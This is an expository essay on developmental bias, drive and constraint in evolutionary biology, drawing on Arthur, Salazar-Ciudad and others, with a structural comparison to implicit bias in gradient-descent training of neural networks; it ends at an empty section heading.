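# Developmental Bias as a Directing Force in Evolution and in Neural Network Training

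## Where variants come from in evolution and in training

Developmental bias is the tendency of an organism's development to produce some variants more readily than others. For instance, a population of animals may produce many young with slightly longer or shorter legs, but hardly any whose left and right legs differ in length. Biologists long described this tendency as a constraint on natural selection. The zoologist Wallace Arthur, and later the evolutionary biologist Tobias Uller and his colleagues, argued that it also helps determine the direction of evolution. In *The effect of development on the direction of evolution* (2004), Arthur asked whether external factors alone orient evolution or whether the way organisms develop does so too.

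Gradient descent, the usual method of training artificial neural networks, tends to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. Researchers call this tendency implicit bias. Training has no population of competing variants, so the comparison with evolution is only structural. Both processes produce some outcomes more often than others, and an observer can describe this unevenness as a push towards some outcomes or as a barrier against the rest.

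### Development produces variants, selection sorts them

An animal starts as a fertilised egg, which has almost no form but already holds the full set of genes. Development is the series of events that leads from the egg to the adult, as cells read genes, divide, move and signal to one another. Biologists call the genes the genotype and the organism's observable form and traits the phenotype. Arthur (2004) points out in *Biased Embryos and Evolution* that offspring differ from their parents only if something has altered development. A fly may turn out smaller than its mother because it had less food as a maggot, or because a gene involved in making a growth hormone has mutated. Evolutionary biologists care mostly about the mutation, because the fly can pass it on.

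A mutation changes an animal's form only by changing its development. The genotype-phenotype map is the relation between genetic differences and the resulting differences in form. According to *Disentangling variational bias* (Cai, Melo and Des Marais, 2025), this map is highly nonlinear and structured, so random mutations do not necessarily produce random changes in form.

Salazar-Ciudad (2021), in *Why call it developmental bias when it is just development?*, gives a small example using a computer model of a flat sheet of embryonic cells. The cells along the front edge secrete a signal that spreads through the sheet and thins out with distance. The other cells respond by contracting on one face, more strongly where there is more signal, so the sheet folds inwards, most sharply near the edge. Mutations can change the strength of the contraction, how much signal the edge cells release, or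 how far it travels. The resulting sheets differ only in how much they curve overall and how quickly the curve flattens out with distance from the edge. A sheet whose curvature rose again further from the edge would require a rather different network of genes and signals, which a lineage would need many separate mutations to reach.

In *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection*, Martin, Camargo and Louis studied biomorphs, the branching line figures that a program by the biologist Richard Dawkins draws from a handful of numerical genes. They found that some figures are many orders of magnitude more likely to arise than others.

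*How many processes are responsible for phenotypic evolution?* (Fusco, 2001) distinguishes the production of variants from sorting, which changes how common each existing type is. Natural selection sorts by traits, since individuals with certain traits live longer or leave more young, while random drift sorts by chance. Either process can make a type disappear, but neither can introduce a new one. In Salazar-Ciudad's wording, development would "propose" the variants of each generation and selection would choose which of them pass to the next.

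### Trait space and variation in every direction

Biologists often draw this process in a trait space, a graph with one axis for each trait measured. Salazar-Ciudad uses the example of a limb, with length on the horizontal axis and width on the vertical one. Each individual is a point, and a population is a cloud of points with the average limb at its centre. An arrow from the average of one generation to the average of the next gives the direction of evolution. If the average limb goes from 30 to 31 centimetres in length and from 5 to 4.9 centimetres in width, the arrow is (+1, −0.1), which points towards longer and slightly thinner limbs. Real studies often measure many traits, but two are enough for the argument.

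Variation is isotropic if new variants, before selection has removed any, are equally likely to differ from the average in every direction. Long thin, long thick, short thin and short thick limbs then arise equally often, and plotting both traits on comparable scales gives a round cloud of points around the average. If longer limbs are usually thicker as well, the cloud is a slanted ellipse and variation is not isotropic.

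The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould illustrated the same contrast with physical objects in *The Pattern of Life's History*. In strict Darwinism, he explained, a population is like a billiard ball because it varies in all directions and rolls wherever natural selection pushes it. He contrasted this with an image from Francis Galton, Darwin's cousin, who compared an organism to a polyhedron resting on one of its faces. The polyhedron also stays put until something hits it, but its shape makes some paths more probable than others and closes some altogether, including paths that would have been advantageous.

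### Why the modern synthesis required variation in every direction

The modern synthesis is the theory that Ernst Mayr, Theodosius Dobzhansky, George Gaylord Simpson and others built around the middle of the twentieth century by combining genetics with Darwin's idea of natural selection. In *Why we don't want another "Synthesis"*, Stoltzfus (2017), a critic of the theory, interprets its founders as saying that selection alone gives evolution its shape and direction, while variation only provides raw material. He cites Mayr's 1963 statement that mutation merely supplies genetic variation while selection brings about evolutionary change, and Gould's summary of Darwinian variation as "random in direction". Many biologists now use the name more loosely, for a tradition or for anything that follows from population genetics, but the argument below concerns the original theory.

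Suppose an animal's fittest limb would be much longer and much thinner than the current average. If variation is isotropic, as many individuals in each generation vary in that direction as in any other. Those individuals leave more offspring, so the average moves towards them. New variants then arise around the new average, and the population evolves towards the best limb along the route where fitness rises most steeply. This route could be predicted just from how fitness depends on limb length and width, so in that sense selection alone would determine the direction.

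Now suppose that development rarely or never produces limbs that are both very long and very thin. Selection for such limbs is as strong as before, but it has little or nothing to act on. Salazar-Ciudad says that in this case the population may evolve limbs that are long but not so thin, or thin but not so long. A forecast based on fitness alone would be wrong because it would leave out which limbs development can produce.

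Defenders of the synthesis had a good empirical reason for not worrying about this. Breeders and experimenters have found that most traits respond to artificial selection, which suggests that there is always plenty of variation. But the finding mostly concerns traits one at a time, so it is weaker evidence that selection can produce any combination of traits. In the slanted ellipse, limbs vary in both length and width, so a breeder could succeed by selecting on either one alone. A breeder who wanted longer and thinner limbs at the same time would be selecting across the narrow side of the ellipse and might make almost no progress.

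One can also accept that variation is uneven but deny that this matters much. *Developmental bias as a cause and consequence of adaptive radiation and divergence* attributes this position to the modern synthesis, in which selection overpowers any bias in the effects of mutations. This position doesn't require variation to be isotropic. A population under steady selection may still evolve long thin limbs if they are merely uncommon, though more slowly and less directly, but it will not if they never arise. Isotropy is therefore needed to credit selection with the whole path a population takes, while some variation in every direction, given enough time, might be sufficient to credit it with where the population ends up.

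Few biologists have stated the isotropic assumption outright, and Salazar-Ciudad treats it mainly as something the argument for selection logically requires. It is explicit, however, in mathematical work. Cai and colleagues cite as an example Fisher's geometric model, a standard tool of population genetics, in which the effects of mutations are uniform across directions of phenotypic space before selection acts. Whether isotropic variation was ever reasonable to expect is a separate dispute, and Salazar-Ciudad thinks no real embryo could produce it.

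### Training a network

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, and returns an output, such as a label. To train it, an engineer collects examples whose correct outputs are known and defines a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct ones. Training means changing the parameters so that the loss falls.

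Gradient descent does this in small steps. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each parameter, and each slope gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter increased a little. A gradient descent step moves every parameter a short way against its slope. Vardi (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*, writes the rule as

θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − η∇L(θₜ₋₁)

where θ stands for all the parameters together, t counts the steps, L is the loss, ∇L is its gradient and η is the step size. The starting values are usually random.

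A toy model with two parameters illustrates the rule. Suppose that one apple and one pear together cost 2 euros, and that the model predicts the price of any basket of apples and pears from a price a for an apple and a price p for a pear. The loss on this single training example is (a + p − 2)². Both prices start at zero, where the loss is 4. The slope is −4 for each parameter, so with a step size of 0.1, the first step raises both prices to 0.40 and lowers the loss to 1.44. The next step raises them to 0.64 and lowers the loss to about 0.52. The steps get smaller as the prices approach 1 euro each, where the loss is zero.

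But 1 euro each is only one of the answers that fit. An apple at 2 euros and a pear at 0 also give a loss of zero, as do an apple at −3 and a pear at 5. Any setting of the parameters that fits all the training data is called an interpolating solution, and there are infinitely many here because there are two parameters and only one training example. These solutions all agree on the training example but differ on new inputs such as a basket of three apples and one pear, for which the three solutions above predict 4, 6 and −4 euros.

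Neural networks in practical use often have far more parameters than training examples. According to Vardi, many settings of such a network's parameters do well on the training data, but most of those do badly on other data. Learning theory had led people to expect such networks to overfit. Vardi illustrates overfitting with points scattered around a polynomial of degree three. A polynomial of degree eight passes closer to the points but predicts new ones worse, because it has fitted the noise. The traditional remedies are to use fewer parameters or to add a penalty to the loss, such as one that grows with the size of the parameters. Yet networks trained by gradient descent often do well on new data without either remedy.

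The common explanation is implicit bias, the tendency of a training algorithm to reach some interpolating solutions rather than others without an explicit penalty. In the fruit example, the loss is the same for an apple at 2 euros and a free pear as for both fruits at 1 euro each. Gradient descent from zero still arrives at equal prices, because in a linear model like this one it ends at the solution nearest to its starting point. "Bias" is a neutral term here, and the solutions that training reaches need not be good in every respect. Vardi mentions that gradient methods tend to find networks in which small changes to the input can cause errors, even where more robust networks exist, and that this can also be seen as a consequence of implicit bias.

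### Towards some outcomes or away from others

Training and evolution match up fairly well. A network's parameters correspond to the genotype, the function it computes to the phenotype, and low loss to high fitness. The network's architecture determines which function the parameters produce, much as development determines which phenotype a genotype produces. Different genotypes can develop into the same phenotype, and Vardi notes that many different parameter settings typically represent the same function.

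Evolution and training differ at the step of sorting. Sorting, as Fusco defines it, operates on a set of alternative types, but gradient descent has only one setting of the parameters at a time, which each step replaces with a slightly different one. Mutations also arise whether or not they help the organism, whereas a gradient step follows from the slope of the loss. An argument about evolution that depends on competition or inheritance therefore does not carry over to training, but one that depends only on the uneven production of outcomes might.

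Suppose that of 100 new limb variants, 40 are longer and thicker than average, 40 are shorter and thinner, 10 are longer and thinner, and 10 are shorter and thicker. One biologist might say that development favours limbs that keep their proportions, and another that it hinders limbs that change them. Both descriptions fit the same numbers because, as Fusco observes, following Arthur, producing few of some forms inevitably means producing relatively more of the others. The standard definition of developmental constraint, from 1985, covers both a bias on the production of variants and a limit on them. Uller, in *Developmental bias and evolution*, likewise holds that development limits what is possible and may also help organisms to adapt and diversify.

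The two descriptions still suggest different expectations. "Favours" implies that the long thin limb remains possible, so strong selection over many generations should produce it. "Hinders" is easily read as "prevents", and if the 10 in 100 were really 0 in 100, no amount of selection would help. The fruit model shows the same difference between unlikely and impossible outcomes. When the apple starts at 1 euro and the pear at 0, gradient descent ends at 1.50 and 0.50, so its tendency towards equal prices depends on the starting point. If the model used a single parameter for the price of any fruit, the prices would be equal from any starting point and with any data.

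Salazar-Ciudad argues that the words biologists use to describe development affect what they study. Those who think of development as a barrier ask why certain forms are missing, while those who think of it as a source of variants ask which forms a particular kind of embryo can produce. Researchers studying gradient descent can similarly ask which solutions training rules out or which ones it steers towards, but it is an open question whether an experiment could distinguish between these two descriptions.

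## Constraint, bias and drive: how the terms were defined

### The 1985 definition

In 1985 the evolutionary biologist John Maynard Smith, the philosopher Richard Burian and several colleagues published *Developmental Constraints and Evolution*, a catalogue of the kinds of constraint that might affect evolution. By their definition, a developmental constraint exists where the make-up or workings of a developing system cause "a bias on the production of variant phenotypes or a limitation on phenotypic variability". According to the philosopher Amundson's *Two Concepts of Constraint*, this was the standard definition by 1994.

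The "or" joins a bias on production, which concerns how often development yields each variant, and a limitation on variability, which concerns how far and in which ways development can vary. Variability here means the propensity of a developmental system to vary, as opposed to the variation now present in a population. A herd of clones has no inherited variation in leg length, but its variability is high if mutations would readily lengthen or shorten the legs.

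The definition covers bias both towards and against particular forms. It leaves out adaptation, as Amundson points out, so a constraint need not make the organism worse off. It also does not specify what unbiased production would look like. *The logic of monsters* treats this omission as a conceptual difficulty, and the dispute over baselines is about how to fill it.

### How "constraint" came to mean prohibition

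In ordinary English, a constraint holds something back. Amundson asked what developmental constraints were supposed to hold back and found that biologists gave two answers.

Biologists have used "constraint" in two senses. In the first, a constraint limits adaptation and explains why an organism falls short of the best possible design. Researchers who study how animals look for food, for example, often calculate which behaviour would bring in the most energy and compare it with what the animal does. If a bird keeps choosing a poor food source when a rich one is available, they look for a constraint, and they may find that the bird cannot tell the two apart by sight. In the second sense, a constraint limits form. Embryologists want to know which forms development can produce, whether or not the missing ones would have been better.

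The two senses can lead to opposite conclusions about the same plant pattern. Leaves, seeds and florets often grow in spirals whose numbers belong to the Fibonacci series (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on, where each number is the sum of the previous two), and other arrangements are rare. Amundson compares two studies of this pattern. In 1977 G. J. Mitchison showed that a simple growth rule produces it. The tip of the stem and the existing leaves release an inhibitor, and each new leaf forms at the first place where the inhibitor has become weak enough. In 1988 K. Niklas simulated how much light plants with different spirals would catch. Some spirals caught less light than others, but changing the tilt or spacing of the leaves could make up the loss. Niklas concluded that the pattern was not, strictly speaking, a developmental constraint.

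Niklas showed only that the spiral need not harm the plant; it was still just as hard to change. His finding matters if "constraint" means a limit on adaptation, but it is irrelevant under the 1985 definition. Anyone who uses the word in Niklas's sense will call a developmental limit a constraint only when it hinders adaptation.

The controversy of the time reinforced this negative sense. In 1979 Gould and the geneticist Richard Lewontin used developmental constraints to attack what they called the adaptationist programme, roughly the habit of explaining almost every trait as an adaptation. According to the philosopher Brigandt in *From Developmental Constraint to Evolvability*, defenders of the modern synthesis typically accepted that constraints existed but saw them as a force that opposed selection and usually lost. A conference abstract, *Why are developmental constraints constraints*,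 suggests that biologists had little choice of metaphor. They already thought of selection as the force that drove populations uphill towards higher fitness, so it was simplest to treat development as resistance to that force.

Advocates of constraint encouraged the same reading. In 1982 Pere Alberch, a developmental biologist who co-wrote the 1985 paper, proposed a thought experiment, which Amundson retells. When the forms of a group of animals are plotted on a graph of two traits, they fall into clusters with empty space between them. Alberch imagined breeding the animals of one cluster for many generations with as little selection as possible, using mutagens to increase variation. The descendants should fill the empty space if selection had cleared it, but leave most of it empty if development had kept it empty. Alberch favoured the second outcome and described the gaps as forms that development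 cannot produce. "Cannot" is a much stronger word than "bias", and a graph of clusters and gaps draws attention to missing forms more than to rare ones.

### Gould's positive sense and Arthur's reply

Gould wanted to keep the word "constraint" and give it a positive sense as well. In a 1989 paper he argued that it had always had two meanings, since people used to say they felt "constrained to speak" when they meant compelled. His definition, which Salazar-Ciudad quotes, covers both "sources of changes" and "restrictions upon change", provided that they come from causes other than those in one's favoured theory. For Gould that theory was the modern synthesis, in which selection is the cause of form, so development counted as a constraint even where it supplied the change.

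Oddly, under this definition, whether something is a constraint would depend partly on what the biologist already believes. A biologist whose theory already lists development among the causes of form would have to stop calling an embryo's properties constraints, even though the embryo had not changed.

Arthur's objection was simpler. In Arthur and Falkenberg's *Developmental bias*, an interview with the science communicator Katrina Falkenberg about fourteen years after his 2004 book, he said that a usage that disappeared perhaps a couple of centuries ago is probably not going to come back. He also wanted another word for a tactical reason. "Natural selection" sounds positive, so anyone who argues for the importance of "developmental constraint" starts at a disadvantage. Arthur compared this to the difficulty of the Victorian biologist Thomas Henry Huxley, who felt on weak ground in debates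 about religion until he invented the word "agnosticism" for his own view.

Arthur is probably right about how modern readers understand "constraint". That is a reason to change the term, but it doesn't affect whether development pushes evolution in some directions. He and Gould agreed that it does. As late as 2002, Gould complained that orthodox Darwinians accepted constraints as limits on selection but were "far less willing" to accept them as causes of evolutionary direction.

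### Arthur's scheme of 2001

Arthur (2001), in *Developmental drive*, uses "developmental reprogramming" for any change in the course that development normally takes in a lineage. A mutation may, for instance, change when or where something happens in the embryo, or how much of it happens. Arthur then asks whether reprogramming is biased, and calls a bias towards some sorts of change "developmental drive" and a bias against others "developmental constraint". Arthur (2002), in *The interaction between developmental bias and natural selection*, explicitly states that "developmental bias" covers both.

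"Drive" in this sense describes probabilities and does not imply that embryos have a goal. The scheme also narrows "constraint", which in 1985 had covered everything Arthur now split into two categories. The table compares the four usages.

| Usage | Development makes a form more common | Development makes a form rarer | Development never produces a form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 definition | constraint | constraint | constraint |
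| Gould | constraint (positive sense) | constraint (negative sense) | constraint (negative sense) |
| Arthur | drive | constraint | constraint |
| Constraint on adaptation | no term | constraint only if the organism is less well adapted as a result | constraint only if the organism is less well adapted as a result |

According to Arthur, a simple logical argument shows that drive and constraint are common and that changes equally probable in all directions are relatively rare. To illustrate, suppose that a lineage can change in four directions. Bias is absent only if each has a probability of exactly one quarter. Any other set of probabilities gives at least one direction more than a quarter (drive) and at least one other less (constraint). Drive and constraint therefore always occur together, and only one of the infinitely many ways to divide the probabilities has neither.

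The argument is sound, but it concerns only whether a bias exists, not how large it is. A direction with a probability of 0.26 counts as drive just as one with 0.9 does. This may explain Arthur's observation that even neo-Darwinians appear to accept that drive and constraint exist and are common. The argument also takes equal probabilities as its baseline, and critics dispute whether that baseline makes sense for either drive or constraint.

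Arthur also claimed that drive and constraint can powerfully influence the direction of evolution. He called this the more controversial claim and thought the influence might be pervasive. The logical argument does not establish this claim, because selection might still override the bias. Testing it requires evidence about how large the biases are and how they combine with selection.

Arthur wrote in 2002 that early neo-Darwinians had answered with an emphatic no when asked whether limits on how mutations alter development help to set evolution's direction. He thought the answer should now be at least "sometimes", and possibly a plain "yes". He traced the disagreement to Darwin, who emphasised that characters vary together, and Alfred Russel Wallace, who emphasised that they vary independently. The slanted ellipse on the graph of limb length and width corresponds to Darwin's view.

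In *Biased Embryos and Evolution*, Arthur went further, arguing that reading a textbook on population genetics and then one on developmental biology would not be enough to understand evolution, because combining the two fields gives an insight into its direction that neither gives alone. Near the end of the book, in a passage that Arthur and Falkenberg reproduce, he responded to Dawkins, who had regarded later work as footnotes to Darwin and Wallace. Arthur agreed that the two men had largely solved the external side of evolution, but he called the internal side "an equal partner rather than a bit-part player". He still agreed with the passage when Falkenberg asked him about it.

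The word "equal" is hard to justify. In the conference abstract *Beyond constraints and spandrels*, Arthur wrote that the major challenge ahead was to measure, in natural populations, both biased variation and how fitness depends on traits. Without those measurements, nobody could say that the partners were equal. It is also unclear what equality would mean if, as he held, neither process sets the direction on its own.

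It is easier to defend the more modest claim that explaining the direction requires both development and selection. This claim also fits Arthur's view of the dispute. He distinguished hard and soft versions of both neo-Darwinism and evolutionary developmental biology, the field that studies how development evolves and how it affects evolution. Only the hard versions, in which either selection or constraint explains nearly everything, are incompatible.

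### Odd and even numbers of legs

Centipedes are a simple test of the distinction between drive and constraint. Geophilomorphs, which are soil-dwelling centipedes, have between 27 and 191 pairs of legs, depending on the species, and the number is always odd. *Early embryonic determination of the sexual dimorphism in segment number*, which gives the same range, calls this a striking example of constraint.

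The number of leg pairs in centipedes varies a good deal both within and between species, but no centipede has 44 or 46 pairs. In *Strigamia maritima*, a species that lives in Britain, individuals have between 43 and 53 pairs, and females in a given population typically have two more than males. Genes influence the number, and the temperature during embryonic development probably does too.

In the interview by Arthur and Falkenberg, Arthur says that development might somehow prohibit even numbers, which would be constraint, or might push centipedes into odd ones, which would be drive. He also mentions natural selection against even numbers, though this makes little sense to him. It is hard to think of a way of life that suits 49 or 51 pairs of legs but not 50. He concludes that "it's the same" whether one calls the pattern constraint or drive. A whole number is either odd or even, so the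 probability of an odd number is one minus the probability of an even number. If the first is 1, the second is 0, which leaves nothing further to find out by experiment.

The cause of the pattern is a separate question. Every centipede has a pair of venom claws just behind the head, and patterns of gene activity suggest that these are modified legs. If the claws are counted as legs, the total number of pairs is always even. Arthur points out that an even total would fit a model in which the embryo first lays down larger units, each of which then becomes two segments.

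Observations of embryos only partly support the model. Brena and Akam (2013), in *An analysis of segmentation dynamics throughout embryogenesis in the centipede Strigamia maritima*, stained embryos of different ages to see where two genes involved in forming segments were active. Most segments began as double units, each marked out in one cycle of gene activity and later divided in two. But this stopped at around the 39th segment, and the last ten or so segments formed one at a time. Whether the final number is odd or even depends on how many single segments follow the double ones, so pairing alone cannot explain why centipedes never stop one segment earlier or later.

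Counts of adult legs also cannot show whether embryos with an even number of leg pairs ever form. Arthur discusses what the philosopher Lancelot Law Whyte called internal selection, meaning natural selection against organisms whose parts work badly together rather than organisms badly suited to their surroundings. If some embryos began to develop an even number of leg pairs and always died, adults would show the same gap, even though development had produced the missing variant. Arthur thinks that centipedes cannot produce it, but he concedes that the relation between internal selection and constraint is a "hugely difficult area".

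### Unequal chances and zero chances

Arthur described the centipedes as a particularly clear but rather unusual example of developmental bias. Most traits have more than two forms. Suppose a mutation can produce one of four variants, A, B, C and D, with probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. If the baseline is an equal probability of 0.25 for each, there is drive towards A and constraint against the other three.

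If the probabilities change to 0.7, 0.15, 0.15 and 0, the drive towards A is as strong as before, and there is still constraint against B, C and D because each is still below 0.25. The description in Arthur's terms is therefore the same, even though D used to turn up about 100 times in every 1,000 and now never does. Neither term captures this difference, because "drive" concerns only A and "constraint" applies both to a probability of 0.1 and to a probability of zero.

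It can be difficult to tell by observation whether development cannot produce D or only rarely does. If D has a probability of 0.1, a biologist who examines 10 new variants will miss it about 35 per cent of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). With 50 variants, the chance of missing it is about half a per cent, so a larger sample can rule out a probability of 0.1. But if D arises once in 10,000 times, even a sample of 1,000 will miss it in about nine cases out of ten. No sample, however large, can show that a probability is exactly zero. To establish that, a biologist also needs to know why development cannot produce the variant.

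A form may also have zero chance of arising only in a single step. In Salazar-Ciudad's model, many mutations could produce the sheet whose curvature rises again, but one mutation could not. Calling a form "impossible" therefore requires a condition, such as "by one mutation from the present form".

In the interview by Arthur and Falkenberg, Arthur said he had originally thought of drive as the opposite of constraint but no longer found it that straightforward. He warned against considering only which forms are possible and which are not, because unequal chances among the possible forms can also strongly influence how evolution proceeds. He mentioned breeding experiments on butterfly eyespots, in which selection overcame one bias but not another.

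Arthur also described bias without calling it positive or negative, as a change that development makes in the amount of variation along one dimension relative to another. If limbs vary four times as much in length as in width, the ratio is the same whether development promotes variation in length or suppresses variation in width. He suggested that biologists might do better to drop these terms for now and study developmental processes, in the hope that better terms would come out of that work.

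Brigandt gives a further reason for doing so. In a play by Molière, a doctor explains that opium makes people sleep because it has a "dormative virtue", which only means that it makes people sleep. Brigandt thinks that explanations in terms of evolvability (an organism's ability to generate viable and heritable variation) or constraint are similarly shallow unless they also describe the developmental mechanism. The same would apply to drive. If 70 per cent of new variants are A, "drive towards A" names that fact without explaining it.

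### Was constraint ever a purely negative idea?

Arthur introduced "drive" because he thought "constraint" had given too negative a picture of development. This suggests that biologists began with a negative idea and later replaced it with a positive one. Brigandt describes both this history and a rival account. Each tries to explain why developmental constraint was central to biologists interested in development and evolution in the 1980s but moved into the background during the 1990s, as evolvability became prominent.

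In the first history, biologists used constraint mainly to show that selection did not explain some feature, but this criticism alone left the feature unexplained. Brigandt compares this to intelligent design, whose supporters attack evolutionary theory without offering an explanation of their own. Evolvability was more useful because an account of how organisms generate variation helps explain evolution and doesn't compete with selection.

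In the second history, constraint was part of a positive programme from the start. Brigandt's main evidence is the published record of the 1981 Dahlem conference on evolution and development, held four years before the standard definition appeared. The participants wrote about developmental mechanisms "facilitating" large evolutionary changes. One group reported that every time someone mentioned a constraint, someone else reinterpreted it as an "evolutionary opportunity".

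The conference volume also gives the example of starfish and their relatives, which have diversified extensively within a five-part symmetry that severely limits their form. Another example is animal cells, which need contact with other cells to divide and migrate. This restricts what each cell can do but lets cells work together as tissues. Günter Wagner made a related argument in 1986 about traits that have to function together. If development makes them vary together, they lose some of their independence, but a complex structure can then change while its parts still fit together.

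These examples differ from the centipede case, where producing no even numbers of leg pairs and producing only odd numbers are the same fact. A cell's dependence on its neighbours and the existence of tissues are separate facts, and the dependence helps to bring tissues about.

Brigandt also counts the idea that new forms can evolve when a lineage escapes from a constraint as a positive use of the term. This evidence is weaker, because the constraint explains why a change did not happen earlier but is still only an obstacle.

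On balance, the texts support the second history, at least for the biologists who developed the concept. The 1985 definition mentions bias before limitation. In 1982, Alberch and George Oster had already described a sequence in which random genetic changes pass through development, emerge as non-random changes in form, and then undergo selection. In this sequence, development acts before selection rather than against it. *The legacy and evolvability of Pere Alberch's ideas* likewise concludes that later writers somewhat exaggerated the contrast between the negative and positive roles of constraints, since neither Alberch nor the 1985 definition treated them as mere limits.

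Brigandt finds some truth in the first history too, and it describes fairly well how defenders of the modern synthesis understood the word. The word's negative connotation has remained a problem. *Evolutionary Developmental Biology and Human Language Evolution* cites the 1985 definition but still calls the term "a bit misleading", because development also channels variation. The more recent *Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity* contrasts the view that biases merely limit what can evolve with the view that they positively affect the direction of evolution.

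If the second history is right, Arthur's "drive" was a new name for what Alberch and others had already been studying as constraint. Brigandt also regards the shift from constraint to evolvability as largely rhetorical, although he thinks it may help other evolutionary biologists accept the research. He notes that natural selection once had the same negative reputation as constraint. In the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, many people thought selection could only eliminate variants and doubted that it could produce anything new.

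## Biased compared with what?

When Arthur argued that drive and constraint are everywhere, he compared development with a baseline in which every change is equally likely. Salazar-Ciudad thinks biologists have no reason to expect equal chances, and that without this expectation "constraint", "bias" and "drive" all misdescribe what development does. He argues that a bias is a departure from an expected distribution, and that biologists who speak of developmental bias are assuming isotropic variation as that distribution. No embryo could produce isotropic variation. He concludes that any reasonable expectation about form must come from development itself, so it makes no sense to describe development as a departure from that expectation.

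### Why a bias needs an expectation

In statistics, a method of estimating a population's average is biased if its results are systematically higher or lower than the true average. Salazar-Ciudad reads the 1985 definition of constraint as a similar comparison, in which the forms in a population must differ from some expected distribution and development must cause the difference. His objection applies whether the forms are rare or absent.

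Calling any inequality a bias still requires an expectation, because a biologist must decide what an equal share is, and that depends on how the variants are sorted. Suppose there are four variants, one of which has a probability of 0.22. An equal share is 0.25, so in Arthur's terms there is constraint against this variant. If a colleague splits one of the other three into two forms, there are five variants and an equal share is 0.20. There is now drive towards the same variant, although the embryos have not changed.

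Continuous traits have a similar problem, because whether variants spread equally in all directions depends on the scale used to measure them. For example, a limb might average 30 centimetres in length and 5 in width, with new variants typically differing from those averages by 1.5 centimetres in length and 0.5 in width. In centimetres, length varies three times as much as width. As a percentage of the average, however, length varies by 5 per cent and width by 10, so width varies twice as much.

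### Did biologists expect variation in every direction?

Salazar-Ciudad sees the isotropic expectation even in the work of people who opposed it. Alberch wrote in 1982 that development could constrain the variation that results from random mutations, so that the possible paths of change "become finite". This wording suggests that mutations have some default effect on form, which development then restricts. Salazar-Ciudad doubts that Alberch believed this, and thinks he started from his opponents' assumption to explain to them why development mattered.

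*The logic of monsters* gives a similar account of how researchers looked for constraints in practice. They defined a space of geometrically possible forms, expected each form to be about equally common, and treated departures from this as evidence of constraint. The paper adds that it is unclear how many evolutionary biologists actually expected the forms to be equally common.

Some research on form never relied on the isotropic expectation. In the 1960s the palaeontologist David Raup built a simple mathematical model of how a mollusc's shell grows as the animal adds material to it. He calculated which shells this kind of growth could produce and asked why some of them don't occur in nature. Salazar-Ciudad approves of this approach because Raup's expectation came from an idea of how shells develop. Since development could produce the missing shells according to his model, Raup could not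 attribute their absence to a developmental constraint. The isotropic expectation was therefore a common habit, but it isn't part of the meaning of "bias".

### Each direction of variation needs a mechanism

An embryo changes shape only if its cells move relative to one another, and animal cells have few ways to cause this movement. They divide, grow, contract, die, stick together, secrete the material between them, and send and receive signals. Cells in different places must also move in different directions, because otherwise the whole tissue would shift without changing shape. Salazar-Ciudad concludes that an organ can vary in a given direction only if particular interactions between cells make that variation possible. To vary in every direction, it would need an extremely complex set of interactions. To his knowledge, nobody has proposed how an embryo could do this.

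Salazar-Ciudad's folding sheet of cells is a simple example. It could vary only in its overall curvature and in how quickly it flattened out. The mutations behind this variation change how strongly one component of the network affects another, without changing the connections. He calls them IS-mutations, for "interaction strength".

Other mutations rewire the network, for instance by adding a gene that previously had no part in the folding. He calls these T-mutations because they change the network's topology, or pattern of connections. The sheet whose curvature rises again would require many of them. T-mutations are probably rare, and most of them open up no new direction, so a population with the original network would very rarely, if ever, contain such a sheet.

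Salazar-Ciudad considers this example typical. He calls the probability that a reasonably complex developmental mechanism allows variation in all directions "absurdly small". He also mentions a proposal that all animal forms are combinations of a few basic shapes, such as tubes, cavities and dense clumps of cells. If so, animal forms can't vary beyond these combinations until cells evolve a new kind of behaviour, which has happened very rarely.

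This is a convincing argument against variation in every direction, but it doesn't show how far real variation falls short of that. The sheet has only two directions partly because the model has only one signal and one response, while real organs involve many of both. Salazar-Ciudad himself cites the few studies that have measured many traits at once in natural populations, and they found variation in many directions, though not in all. Someone who believes selection alone sets the course of evolution could accept that result if the missing directions were few or seldom useful.

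### Can the source of a distribution also be biased?

The last step of the argument is that development cannot distort a distribution that it produces. Genes affect an animal's shape only by changing how its cells interact, so without development there would be no shapes to distort. *The logic of monsters* gives the example of a lizard with thirteen fingers. It is unclear what it would mean to call such a hand "genetically possible" but prohibited by development, because genes cannot make a hand without development.

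Something that produces a distribution can, however, still be biased, as a loaded die is when compared with a fair one. But embryos have no equivalent of the fair die to be compared with.

A baseline also doesn't have to be something that could exist. Geneticists often compare real populations with the Hardy–Weinberg proportions, the mix of genotypes that would arise in an infinitely large population with random mating and no selection, mutation or migration. No such population exists, but the comparison is useful because a departure from these proportions means that at least one of the conditions has failed, and geneticists can then find out which. A departure from isotropic variation is much less informative. If Salazar-Ciudad is right about embryos, it means only that the variants came from an embryo. Isotropic variation can still be used to measure how lopsided a distribution of variants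 is, as long as nobody assumes that the lopsidedness needs a special cause.

### Drive, constraint and enablement

Arthur introduced "drive" to give development a positive role, but Salazar-Ciudad objects that the terms positive and negative both imply "a reference system with a zero". Saying that development drives a lineage towards longer limbs means that longer limbs arise more often than they otherwise would. If "otherwise" means isotropic variation, drive has the same faulty baseline as constraint. Salazar-Ciudad makes the same objection to Gould's positive constraints, which still depend on the assumption that form could vary in all directions by default.

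In the conference abstract *Why are developmental constraints constraints*, Amundson asked why biologists interested in development did not speak of developmental "enablement" or "facilitation", since development enables evolutionary change as much as it limits it. He gave a historical explanation, the dominance of selection in evolutionary theory, but the choice of baseline also matters. Development constrains compared with a space in which every form is equally available, because it removes some of those forms, but it can only enable compared with no development at all, because a fertilised egg would then remain a single cell and every other form would be missing.

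Salazar-Ciudad wants to describe development in an "exclusively positive way", as the reason form can vary in some directions at all. This amounts to choosing the second comparison, which is sensible. But every embryo makes some variation possible compared with no embryo, so this comparison cannot distinguish one kind of development from another.

Ramsey and Villegas (2024), in *Developmental Channeling and Evolutionary Dappling*, use an example from physics to illustrate how one cause can both limit and enable. A person who became twice as tall with the same proportions would weigh eight times as much but be only four times as strong, because strength depends on the cross-section of the muscles. This person could jump the same distance as before, which is only half as far relative to height. The same law allows a flea to jump more than fifty times its own length. The law looks like a constraint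 to someone scaling a human up and like an opportunity to someone scaling a human down.

### Variational properties

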